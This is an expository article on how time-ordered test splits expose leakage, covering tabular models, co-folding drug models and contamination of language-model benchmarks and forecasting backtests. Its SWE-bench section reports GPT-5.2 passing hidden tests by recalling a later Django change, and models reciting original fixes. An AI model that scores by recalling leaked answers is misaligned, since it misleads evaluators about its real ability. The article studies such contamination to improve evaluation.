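Cai and Ye recommend training on the newest rows before the test period and validating on the oldest, so that the validation set is about as far before the training data as the test set is after it. This split improved results by 2.18%, almost the same as random validation, and increased the standard deviation by only 17%.

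Using a backward validation set assumes that change backwards in time resembles change forwards. Cai and Ye support this with measurements showing that periods the same distance apart tend to differ by similar amounts. The assumption is weakest for the unevenly spread housing and discount tables. On the rumour dataset Weibo 20, BERT did far better under a backward split than under a forward one, so a backward validation set would have made BERT look much more durable than it was, though it might still have ranked BERT correctly against other models.

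### Choosing a model and scoring it are separate tasks

A validation set is good enough for choosing a model if the model that does best on it also does best on later data, even if the scores themselves are wrong. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time on a random validation set and 80% on later data, while model B is right 88% and 78% of the time. Both validation scores are ten points too high, but choosing the model with the higher score still gives the better one. If B were right on 84% of the later data, the same method would give the worse one.

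A bank may also use the final score to decide whether to deploy the model at all, or how much money to set aside for bad loans, so an error of ten points in that score matters even if the bank has chosen the best model available. The test set should therefore match the model's future use as closely as possible, however the developer chose the model.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Rubachev and colleagues object to shuffling the test data, which Cai and Ye never do. They disagree about whether to reserve the newest rows for validation, and this affects how the models rank. With random validation, ModernNCA's results on later data improved by 2.53% and XGBoost's by 1.79%, so TabReD's validation split probably caused part of the retrieval-based models' poor results.

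Random validation can also choose badly, as it did in the DomainBed experiments with coloured digits. The loan table may be a milder example. Here is the AUC on later loans with each kind of validation set:

| Method | TabReD's validation set | Random | Oldest rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| LightGBM | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.860 |
| CatBoost | 0.859 | 0.858 | 0.862 |
| TabM | 0.855 | 0.828 | 0.829 |
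| ModernNCA | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.838 |

XGBoost and LightGBM did worse with random validation and recovered when the validation set consisted of the oldest loans. Both setups let them train on recent loans, so a long delay between training and test data can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a random validation set covers the same weeks as the training set and so favors settings that exploit the date, as Rubachev and colleagues suspected of tree ensembles. But the neural network TabM didn't recover, and the training sets also differed in how many of the oldest loans they included. The evidence is weak at most, because XGBoost's drop is only about twice its standard deviation under random validation.

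A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by choosing the settings first and then refitting the model on every row before the cut-off date, including the validation rows. This removes the extra delay. With a neural network, however, no validation rows are left for deciding when to stop training, so the developer has to reuse the stopping point from the earlier run.

### Giving the model the date

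Cai and Ye tested whether MLP, MLP-PLR and ModernNCA do better when given the date as a feature instead of having to infer it. Adding the date as a single number made results on later data 0.05% worse on average. Splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second made them 0.39% worse, mainly because the plain MLP's error on cooking times rose from 0.482 to 0.541.

Representing the date by its position in daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles, with an optional steady trend, improved results by 0.54% on average, though most of the gain came from the plain MLP. A restaurant that is slow on Friday evenings will probably still be slow on Friday evenings after the cut-off date, so a model can keep using that relation, whereas a rule about one particular month in the training data is no longer useful.

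### Flight delays over fifteen days

The comparison of seven neural networks on flight delays covers a much shorter period. *Aeolus* uses 287,845 flights from the first fifteen days of June 2024, and its time-ordered test set is the final fifth, about three days. Average AUC rose by 0.057 under a random split, from 0.582 to 0.639. AUC rose for all seven networks, but accuracy rose for only four.

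The choice of the best model depended more on the measure than on the split. The network AutoInt had the highest AUC under both splits, while TabulaRNN had the highest accuracy under both, tied with another network, SAINT, in the time-ordered test. Below AutoInt, the AUC ranking changed considerably between splits. TabulaRNN rose from sixth under the time-ordered split to second under the random one, and Tangos fell from second to fifth.

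The flight data probably contain a lot of leakage. A storm can delay hundreds of flights at one airport, and shuffling puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The features include the airport and the day of the month, so a network could learn that flights at a particular airport were delayed on a particular day. Holding out whole days would prevent this without requiring every test day to come after the training days. *Aeolus* holds out whole days in another experiment, on flights from all of 2024, but it uses different features and models there, so the scores can't be compared.

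Another experiment, on flights from 2020, supports Cai and Ye's point about old training data. Three models predicted delays in September and October after training on flights from either March to August or only July and August. All three had a higher AUC with the shorter training period, even though the longer one included all the same flights. For the MLP, AUC rose from 0.533 to 0.553. The extra months, March to June, were in the most severe phase of the pandemic, when air traffic was far from normal.

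### The smallest decline is not the best choice

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compares 21 neural networks by how much their accuracy declines over time. The networks classify American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. For each cut-off year, the researchers trained the networks on 70% of the portraits up to that year, then tested them on the held-out 30% from the cut-off year and on all the portraits from later years. They define decay as accuracy on the cut-off year minus average accuracy across the later years.

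This has an advantage over most comparisons of random and time-ordered splits, because both scores come from the same trained network. Neither the amount nor the age of the training data can explain the difference. The results, averaged over cut-off years, include:

| Network | Held-out portraits from the cut-off year | Later years | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-L | 93% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
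| MLP-L | 85% | 72.7% | 12.2 points |
| DINOv3-S | 66% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
| MLP-S | 69% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |

CNN-L is a large convolutional network, which detects small patterns anywhere in an image. DINOv3-S is a network trained on other images, with only a new final layer trained on the portraits. MLP-L and MLP-S are large and small multilayer perceptrons.

CNN-L was the most accurate of all 21 networks both on the held-out portraits and on later years, although the held-out portraits overstated its later accuracy by almost 14 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in use, which is true by their measure of decay. But a developer who chose the network with the smallest decay would have picked MLP-S, which was right 62.3% of the time on later years, compared with 79.0% for CNN-L. Small decay does not imply high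 accuracy, since random guessing would have no decay. CNN-L's advantage does not last indefinitely, because all the networks approach chance level on the most distant years.

Decay also depends on the cut-off year, since some years are harder than others. With training data up to 1944, CNN-L's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 80.2%. With data up to 1978, it rose from 85.9% to 91.4%, and 18 of the 21 networks did better on later portraits than on those from 1978. The networks didn't change after training, so the later portraits must have been easier for them.

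The pattern was similar when the researchers predicted star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews. DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, had the smallest decay, a rise in error of 0.043, but its average error on later reviews was 0.849. A small transformer trained on the reviews had twice the decay but a lower average error on later reviews, 0.776. For classifying scientific abstracts by subject, the networks trained on the abstracts scored within about a point of one another on held-out abstracts and lost about three points on later ones, so the choice between them mattered little under either test.

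## Drug discovery: later data that resemble earlier data

Even under a time-ordered split, the test examples may closely resemble the training examples. Chemists who find a molecule with a useful effect usually make and test dozens of variants of it. A molecule tested this year may therefore differ by only a few atoms from one tested last year.

Robert Sheridan, a chemist at the drug company Merck, compared three kinds of split in *Time-Split Cross-Validation as a Method for Estimating the Goodness of Prospective Prediction* (2013). His models predicted a molecule's activity from its structure. For each split, he compared the models' R², which measures how closely predictions follow the measured values, with their R² on genuinely new predictions. The time-ordered split came closest. The random split's R² was too high, and a split that imitated leaving out a whole chemical class gave one that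 was too low.

Under a random split, nearly every test molecule has close relatives in the training set. If a whole class is left out of training, its members have none. Real projects usually fall between these extremes, because chemists keep extending old series and occasionally start new ones. A time-ordered test set has roughly the same mixture, so it gives a good forecast of how a model will perform in a real project. But a good overall score doesn't show how the model would do on the new series alone.

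### Predicting how a molecule sits in a protein

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a hollow called a pocket. A small molecule that attaches to a protein is called a ligand, and its position and shape in the pocket are its pose. Co-folding models take the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure, and predict the three-dimensional arrangement of both together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures.

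In *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues tested four such models with a training cut-off date of 30 September 2021: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. The journal version, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (2026), adds comparisons with older methods.

The researchers collected structures released between the cut-off date and 9 January 2025. They kept good-quality X-ray structures with ligands of suitable size. Where several very similar proteins held the same ligands, they kept only one. The remaining 2,600 protein–ligand systems make up the Runs N' Poses benchmark.

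Each model made 25 predictions per system, and the main score uses the one with the highest confidence. A prediction counts as correct only if the root-mean-square distance between the ligand's predicted and true atom positions is less than 2 ångströms, which is slightly more than the length of a carbon-carbon bond. The predicted contacts between ligand and protein must also score above 0.8 out of 1.

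A public review of Škrinjar and colleagues' preprint points out that AlphaFold 3's developers chose between versions of the model using structures from after the cut-off date. Some of those structures may also be in the benchmark, which could make AlphaFold 3's score slightly too high.

### Measuring how familiar a test case is

For each test system, Škrinjar and colleagues searched the training structures for the closest match, using this measure:

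similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap

Pocket coverage is the percentage of the test pocket's amino acids that line up with those of the training pocket. Ligand overlap, from 0 to 1, measures how well the two ligands match in shape and placement of chemical features. The similarity is the product of the two, so 80% coverage and an overlap of 0.7 give 56. The score is low if either the pocket or the ligand pose is very different from the training example.

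Simpler checks miss many close matches. Researchers often treat a protein as new if its sequence is less than 40% identical to any protein's in the training data, but proteins from one family can differ that much and still bind a ligand in the same way. Ligands with different chemical formulas can also have nearly the same pose.

By this measure, 75% of the ligands in the benchmark had a similarity above 50, even though every structure came after the cut-off date and the researchers had removed the most obvious repeats. The figure was 87% in an older benchmark, which *PoseBusters* (2023) had designed to contain no complexes from the training data of the methods it tested, but which still included closely similar ones.

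All four models did worse as similarity fell. AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead of the others but declined in much the same way. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, calls the decline almost linear and notes that below a similarity of 80 the results fall clearly short of the 80–90% success that most co-folding studies report. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* reports about 20% success for the most novel poses. Morehead and Cheng (2024) also found that novel poses still challenged AlphaFold 3 on a separate benchmark.

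### How an average hides the unfamiliar cases

Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, an online version of the benchmark, lists the number of systems at each level of similarity, excluding ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data. The table below combines some of these groups. The counts are real, but the success rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Similarity to training data | Systems | Success rate (constructed) | Correct predictions |
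|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 | 20% | 15 |
| 20–50 | 527 | 45% | 237 |
| 50–80 | 993 | 70% | 695 |
| 80–100 | 477 | 90% | 429 |
| All | 2,073 | 66% | 1,376 |

The average success rate is 66%, but the model succeeds on only 20% of the least familiar cases. Those cases make up less than 4% of the total, so they hardly affect the average. A new model that raised success on them from 20% to 50% would raise the average by about one point, as would one that raised success on the most familiar cases from 90% to 95%.

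The average success rate can also rise without any improvement within a group. Suppose a later cut-off date adds training structures that move 200 systems from the 20–50 group to the 50–80 group. If each group's success rate stays the same, the average rises from 66% to 69%.

Something similar seems to have happened with Boltz-2, whose training data ran to 1 June 2023 and included more than 25,000 additional entries. Škrinjar and colleagues compared it with Boltz-1 on systems released after that date, measuring similarity against each model's own training data. More of the systems fell into the familiar groups for Boltz-2, but the extra data didn't discernibly improve success within groups of equal similarity.

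### Unfamiliar or simply harder?

Škrinjar and colleagues used docking to test whether the least similar systems were also the hardest for any method, which could explain the decline. Docking is an older technique that uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a protein of known shape. When they gave the docking program the true shape and location of the pocket, it did about equally well at every level of similarity, so odd ligands or faulty experimental structures are unlikely to explain the decline.

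This control is only partly conclusive because it supplies the shape of the pocket, which a co-folding model has to predict. When the researchers docked ligands into AlphaFold 3's predicted proteins instead, success again depended on similarity to the training data. Some unfamiliar pockets may be harder because they change shape more when a ligand binds.

The researchers also tested a copying method that works much like the nearest-neighbour rule. They took the closest training structure, placed the new ligand over the old one so that their shared parts matched, and adjusted it slightly to remove clashes. For the more familiar systems, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3, especially when only the ligand's position counted. Nobody could use this exact method on a new case, because the researchers used the true pose to find the closest match. But it shows that a high score on familiar cases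 requires no general knowledge of how molecules bind.

Walters describes an experiment by Matthew Masters and colleagues that tested AlphaFold 3's reliance on the pocket more directly. They replaced every amino acid within 3.5 ångströms of the ligand with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of what held the ligand in place. AlphaFold 3 still put the ligand close to where it had been in the original protein. The distance from the original pose rose from 0.9 to 1.0 ångströms for one protein, from 0.4 to 0.7 for another and from 1.1 to 2.0 for the third. This is like recolouring a digit to see whether the prediction changes, but here the prediction should have changed and mostly didn't. Three proteins are too few to show how general this result is.

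Models can also fail on examples that resemble their training data. Walters also discusses work by Eva Nittinger and colleagues on 16 proteins, each with one ligand that binds in the main pocket and another that binds elsewhere. Co-folding models often put the second ligand in the main pocket too. All these structures predate 2021, so the correct answers were probably in the training data. But most of the structures for these proteins have a ligand in the main pocket, and the models may have reproduced that more common pattern.

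### Forecasting usefulness and showing a general rule

The average on later structures still estimates how often a model will be right on future cases with the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar systems. If a company will mostly work on familiar systems, that estimate is the one it needs, and whether the model copies old poses or has learned some physics makes little practical difference.

But the forecast depends on the mix of cases. With the invented success rates in the table, the model would be right 86% of the time for a company refining a well-known type of drug, if 80% of its cases were in the most familiar group and 20% in the next. It would be right 40% of the time for a company starting on a new protein, if 40% of its cases were in the 0–20 group, 40% in the 20–50 group and 20% in the 50–80 group. Success rates by group are therefore more useful than a single average, since each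 company can weight them by its own expected mix.

People in the field disagree about that mix. According to Walters, the optimistic view, held mainly by developers of co-folding methods, is that most drug discovery involves familiar cases, while many others in drug discovery believe that most of the effort goes into new targets. He thinks the truth is probably in between.

*Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on ligands of one coronavirus protein, using structures determined after the models' cut-off dates. Each model placed more than half of the ligands to within 2 ångströms. In a later version, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, the three models put 90–92% of ligands in the right part of the site, compared with 80% for a docking program that was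 given an experimental structure of the protein. Many of these ligands were chemically unlike those in the training data, so the models did more than copy known molecules. However, the test covered only one site on one protein, and putting a ligand in the right part of the site is much easier than getting its pose right.

*Pearl* (Dobles, Jovic and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company Genesis Molecular AI, gives contrary evidence. The company tested models on public structures from Runs N' Poses and on 111 structures from its own drug programmes, assembled to be unlike the public training data. A prediction counted as a success if it was within 2 ångströms of the experimental structure and physically possible. The success rate of the open model Boltz-1x fell from 74.3% on the public structures to 36.6% on the company's own. The rate for the company's model, also called Pearl, fell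 from 85.2% to 62.0%.

These figures are for the best of five predictions. Only someone who already knows the answer can identify the best one, so a user would get worse results. The company also chose the private test and sells work based on one of the models in it. Still, both tests used cases from well after both models' cut-off dates, and the large drop came from changing the kind of case.

### Developers' replies and newer models

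Dobles and colleagues argue that Pearl has learned transferable rules because it outperforms other models on the least familiar public cases. They attribute much of the improvement to artificial training structures generated from public data with physics-based methods. But they concede that Pearl is less accurate on unfamiliar data and still makes errors typical of memorisation. Its lead over other models is evidence of better generalisation, but the remaining drop in accuracy suggests that it still relies partly on familiar poses.

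Isomorphic Labs (2026), which developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, acknowledges that benchmarks showed AlphaFold 3 to be less accurate on structures unlike its training data. The company reports that its new system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the group of structures least similar to that data. The blogger Dubach gives the figures as 50% for IsoDDE and roughly 23% for AlphaFold 3.

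In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi calls IsoDDE a major advance but says that "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals notes that nobody outside the company knows how much private structural data may have contributed. The benchmark's similarity groups compare test systems only with public structures, so if a developer trained on private structures of related proteins, some cases in the least similar group would resemble the training data. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, based on the gains his own team was getting.

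Open models from 2026 have made less progress on these cases. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four models on 90 ligands from the least similar group, and combined three of them with its own method, SoupFold:

| Model | Success alone | Success with SoupFold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 29% | – |
| ESMFold2 | 28% | 29% |
| Protenix | 21% | 26% |
| OpenDDE | 16% | 24% |

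With 90 ligands, a success rate of 29% has a margin of error of about nine points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. AlphaFold 3's 29% here is therefore also compatible with the 23% that Dubach reports. IsoDDE's 50% would be a clear improvement on either figure if the model had no additional relevant data.

A chemist with a new protein can't work out in advance which group her case belongs to, because the similarity measure requires the ligand's true pose, which is what she wants to predict. The models' own confidence scores are only a partial substitute. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) examined seven models on Runs N' Poses. When a model's 25 predictions included both right and wrong poses, the most confident one was right 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for one chosen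 at random.

Broster and colleagues propose checking how closely the 25 predictions agree. Their agreement score separated correct from incorrect top predictions with an average AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for the usual confidence score. It also did better than the benchmark's similarity measure, even though it doesn't need the true pose. Predictions can agree and still be wrong, because a model may return the same wrong pose every time. Even when all 25 predictions were within half an ångström of one another, about 7% of them were wrong.

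## Language models: test questions written after the training data

Anyone testing a co-folding model can search the public archive of structures it learned from, but few developers of large language models publish their training text. There is so much of this text that even the developers can't easily tell whether it contains a given test question. Randomly holding back a fifth of a set of exam questions doesn't help, because if the whole set was on the web, the model may already have trained on every question and answer.

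A language model's training data may include the questions later used to test it. Researchers call this contamination, a form of leakage. The usual remedy is a time-ordered test, which uses questions published after the model's training cut-off date. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), an early example, compared how often GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved programming problems from before and after their cut-off dates. A lower score on later problems may mean that a model had memorised earlier answers, but the later problems could also be harder, or the model's knowledge could be out of date.

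### Programming problems dated by contest

Programming websites hold regular contests with new problems, so each problem has a clear date of first publication. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode and AtCoder. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and its score was the share of programs that passed every test. The researchers then compared each model's scores on problems from before and after its training cut-off date. If the developer had not published a cut-off date, they used the release date, because a model can't have trained on text written after its release.

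A DeepSeek base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month of its release. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so chance could easily shift a monthly score by ten points, but not by sixty. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, after its stated cut-off date. Codestral's score fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable falls.

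Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady. If the models were worse at later programming problems in general, their scores should have fallen on both sites. The contrast suggests that some training sets included LeetCode problems with their solutions, although LeetCode's problems could also have become harder while AtCoder's did not.

These results are now out of date because current models have cut-off dates later than all 511 problems. A benchmark that relies on question dates needs a constant supply of new questions, and a fair comparison between models can use only questions written after the most recent cut-off date among them. Jain and colleagues based their main comparisons on problems from September 2023 onwards. This removed the DeepSeek models' advantage but still included two months of problems from before GPT-4o's cut-off date.

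### Bug fixes already in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, has a fixed set of 500 tasks taken from bug reports in twelve public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. The original repairs and the projects' later release notes are public.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a direct test of whether models could recall these repairs. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, with up to 15 attempts. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 could see the official fix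 and might have revealed it, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

Recalling a fix doesn't prove that a model uses it when solving the task. But in one task from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 used knowledge of the project's later history to pass the hidden tests. Those tests require a setting named `edit_only` that the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for, so a competent programmer without that knowledge would probably fail them. GPT-5.2 mentioned the setting in its written reasoning, along with the version of Django that introduced it.

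OpenAI also reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). If none of those 82 could be solved without inside knowledge, a model without such knowledge could not score above about 84% on the full benchmark. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have depended on contamination.

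Newer questions reduce contamination, but they still need sound tests. OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the original benchmark "Flawed".

### Forecasting events that have already happened

The surest way to test a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. Because that can take years, researchers often run a backtest, in which a model "forecasts" an event whose outcome is already known and is meant to use only information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information can still leak into the test.

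Search results can hint at later events even when they are restricted to earlier pages. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, the top results concerned American politics. One page had the wrong date. Another, which explained the Electoral College, was probably a genuine older page that ranked highly only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A filter that removes later pages would not remove this clue, because the ranking reflects later events.

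El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are. For each of 393 forecasting questions, they searched Google with a date filter set to the day the question opened and used a language model to grade about 100 pages. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave the answer outright. One question from 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database first published in 2017, which its editors updated through 2023. For a question about new members of NATO, the search returned a page supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland's entry in 2023.

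Pages that leaked the answer made forecasts much more accurate. The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. But the researchers had chosen these questions because at least one page revealed the answer, so the effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

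The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have a known answer in 2025 only if that answer was "no". A model that can infer the test date can therefore answer correctly without any other information. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction. The clinical-trial registry had a similar problem, because recent trials entered the dataset only if they had finished quickly. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

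A model's published cut-off date may also be wrong. When asked about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off date of October 2023 normally responded that it had no knowledge of one. When the prompt gave the cut-off date as November 2023, the model responded with the correct date of the meeting, 15 November. Paleka and colleagues say they can't confirm this as a leak, because newspapers had discussed a possible November visit in October and the exact day could have been a guess. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the stated cut-off date and the test questions, or using the model's release date as the cut-off instead.

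Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date only partly removes the effect of that knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between questions from before and after the models' cut-off dates. When the models also had to write out their reasoning, more than 98% of it did not mention later events, but a gap remained.

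### Three explanations of a fall

A fall in accuracy after the cut-off date could have at least three causes. The model may have memorised answers to the earlier questions. The new questions may be harder. Or the model may rely on patterns in its training text that no longer hold. For example, a model trained on text from two decades of low inflation might underestimate the chance of a sudden rise, even if it had memorised no inflation figures. Only this third cause involves the kind of spurious relation that time-ordered tests are supposed to expose.

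The three causes lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | Recall | Harder questions | Outdated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with different cut-off dates on the same questions | Each falls at its own cut-off date | All fall at the same time | The model with older training data usually does worse |
| People who answer at the time | No fall | Fall | Usually no fall |
| Shape of the fall | Sudden, near the cut-off date | Depends on the questions | Usually gradual |
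| Same questions in new words | Fall shrinks | Fall remains | Fall remains |

Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.1, which has a cut-off date in September 2024, with DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a cut-off date about three months later. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.204 and DeepSeek had 0.136, where lower is better. On questions later than both cut-off dates, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek scored 0.23, so DeepSeek was not the better forecaster in general.

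Human forecasters on the website Metaculus found the earlier and later questions about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. The models' average score worsened from 0.11 to 0.24, so harder questions can explain very little of their decline.

Li and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to leaked outcomes, which is probably right for most of it. But DeepSeek's training text also covered the background to the events of late 2024, which GPT-5.1's did not. That background would improve a person's forecasts even if they didn't know the outcomes. Comparing the two models on the same questions rules out a difference in difficulty, but it can't separate recall of outcomes from fresher background knowledge, because both depend on the cut-off date.

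### A sudden jump or a gradual decline

Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that a model can score lower on later questions without having recalled the answers to earlier ones. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cut-off date, so none could have seen an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to human forecasts made at the time, on the earlier half of their questions. The usual comparison of earlier and later scores would have flagged all four as contaminated.

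They also prove that no analysis of one model's scores alone can separate recall from forecasting skill. Suppose a model's Brier score on old questions is 0.12. Without recall, its score might still be 0.12, or it might be 0.20, with recall accounting for the 0.08 improvement. Both possibilities produce the same data, however many questions the researcher adds. She needs outside information, such as a clean model for comparison or an assumption about how forecasting skill changes over time.

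Zhang and Stadie mainly assume that genuine skill changes gradually, whereas recall of outcomes stops at the cut-off date. They therefore look for a sudden change at that date, and compare each model with others that have no cut-off date nearby to allow for changes in difficulty. They used this method on an expanded LiveCodeBench with 1,055 problems. The table shows how far each model's lead over the comparison models fell, in percentage points, from the 160 days before a date to the 160 days after it. A negative number means that the model gained on the comparison models.

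| Date tested | GPT-4o (cut-off October 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (cut-off April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | 9.5 |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | 6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | 12.8 |

Only the losses at each model's own cut-off date are statistically significant. Claude's loss of 6.9 in May comes from almost the same problems as its loss of 9.5 in April, and its loss of 12.8 in December has a far wider margin of error because the data end soon afterwards. GPT-4o did not keep getting worse through 2024, as it should have if outdated knowledge were the main cause. These results are good evidence that both models recalled some of the older problems.

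The researchers checked their method by creating contamination themselves. They trained two copies of one model on the same filler text and on news-style documents about real forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Both copies gained the same background knowledge, so any difference between them had to come from the outcomes. The difference in Brier score was about 0.01 with one document per question and 0.063 with 64. On questions for which neither copy had received documents, the scores did not differ significantly.

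Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a model's score considerably. Suppose that without any such memory, the model gives a 30% chance to something that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. If partial recall moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%, the score drops to about 0.12, which is three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

Results for recent models are mixed. On forecasting questions, none of four leading models did significantly worse after its own cut-off date relative to models from other developers. When Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that the related models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini had made before the outcomes were known, they found a significant jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off. However, that estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cut-off, and the comparison with other developers' models gave 0.034, which could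 be chance. The other results do not prove that those models were uncontaminated, because the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11.

### Isolating outdated patterns

Gradual declines are harder to explain. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) used language models to write more than 31,000 questions from daily news articles published between 2020 and 2024. The tested models' accuracy declined fairly smoothly over the five years, by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models recent news articles raised their scores, but the decline continued.

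If the models had only lacked recent facts, giving them the articles should have removed much of the decline. Outdated patterns could therefore be part of the cause, since a model can be given new facts and still apply old rules to them. But the articles may not have contained the relevant facts, and later questions may have been harder. Recall can also decline gradually for events closer to the cut-off date, because people keep writing about an event for years, so a training set contains much less about the last few months it covers.

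A cleaner test would compare two versions of a model with different training cut-off dates, using only questions written after both dates. Neither version could recall an answer, and both would face equally difficult questions. If the versions were otherwise alike, any advantage the newer one had would have to come from fresher knowledge or more current patterns. To distinguish between these, a researcher could give both versions the same recent facts and see whether the advantage remained.

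Commercial models rarely differ only in their cut-off dates. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that interpret central-bank statements, instead uses a series of versions from one model family with known cut-off dates. It also gives models only a date and asks about an outcome they could know only from later text, much as the rumour researchers predicted labels from the digits of a tweet's ID. A model can beat random guessing on such a question without recalling the answer, by guessing what usually happens, so an earlier version of the same model is a fairer baseline.

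### What a steady score leaves open

A model's score can stay steady across its cut-off date even when the model trained on the source of the test questions. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on the original problems after their cut-off dates, but showed no clear fall on the reworded versions. This is further evidence that the original fall came from recall, because harder problems should have stayed harder when reworded. It also means that a steady score can depend on how the questions are worded.

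The same researchers wrote two kinds of question from the same scientific papers. When models had to fill in missing words in a paper's summary, they usually did worse on papers that appeared after their cut-off dates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, fell from 45.1% to 41.5%. On questions that a language model had written from the papers' theorems, eight models did better on later papers, by an average of 2.2 points.

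To test whether this steadiness meant that the papers were absent from training, Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training text is public. They chose 40 papers from that text and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in questions and 17.5% of the time for model-written ones. The papers were in the training text in both cases, but they had much less influence on the answers to the model-written questions. The percentages are rough because they come from only 40 papers.

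New questions can also follow old templates. A programming contest may reuse a familiar route-finding problem with a new story, and a model that has memorised the standard solution will solve it as easily as last year's version. Its success isn't evidence that it can solve unfamiliar kinds of problem. Grouping the new problems by similarity to older ones, as Škrinjar and colleagues did with proteins and ligands, would show how much of the score comes from familiar types.

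Templates can contain spurious relations too. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the true-or-false questions in Dai and colleagues' dataset by using shortcuts in the questions. One question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that unless it had happened, so the detail alone suggests that the answer is "yes". If later questions are produced the same way, that clue will work as well after a model's cut-off date as before it, and testing the model on them won't reveal that it relies on the clue.
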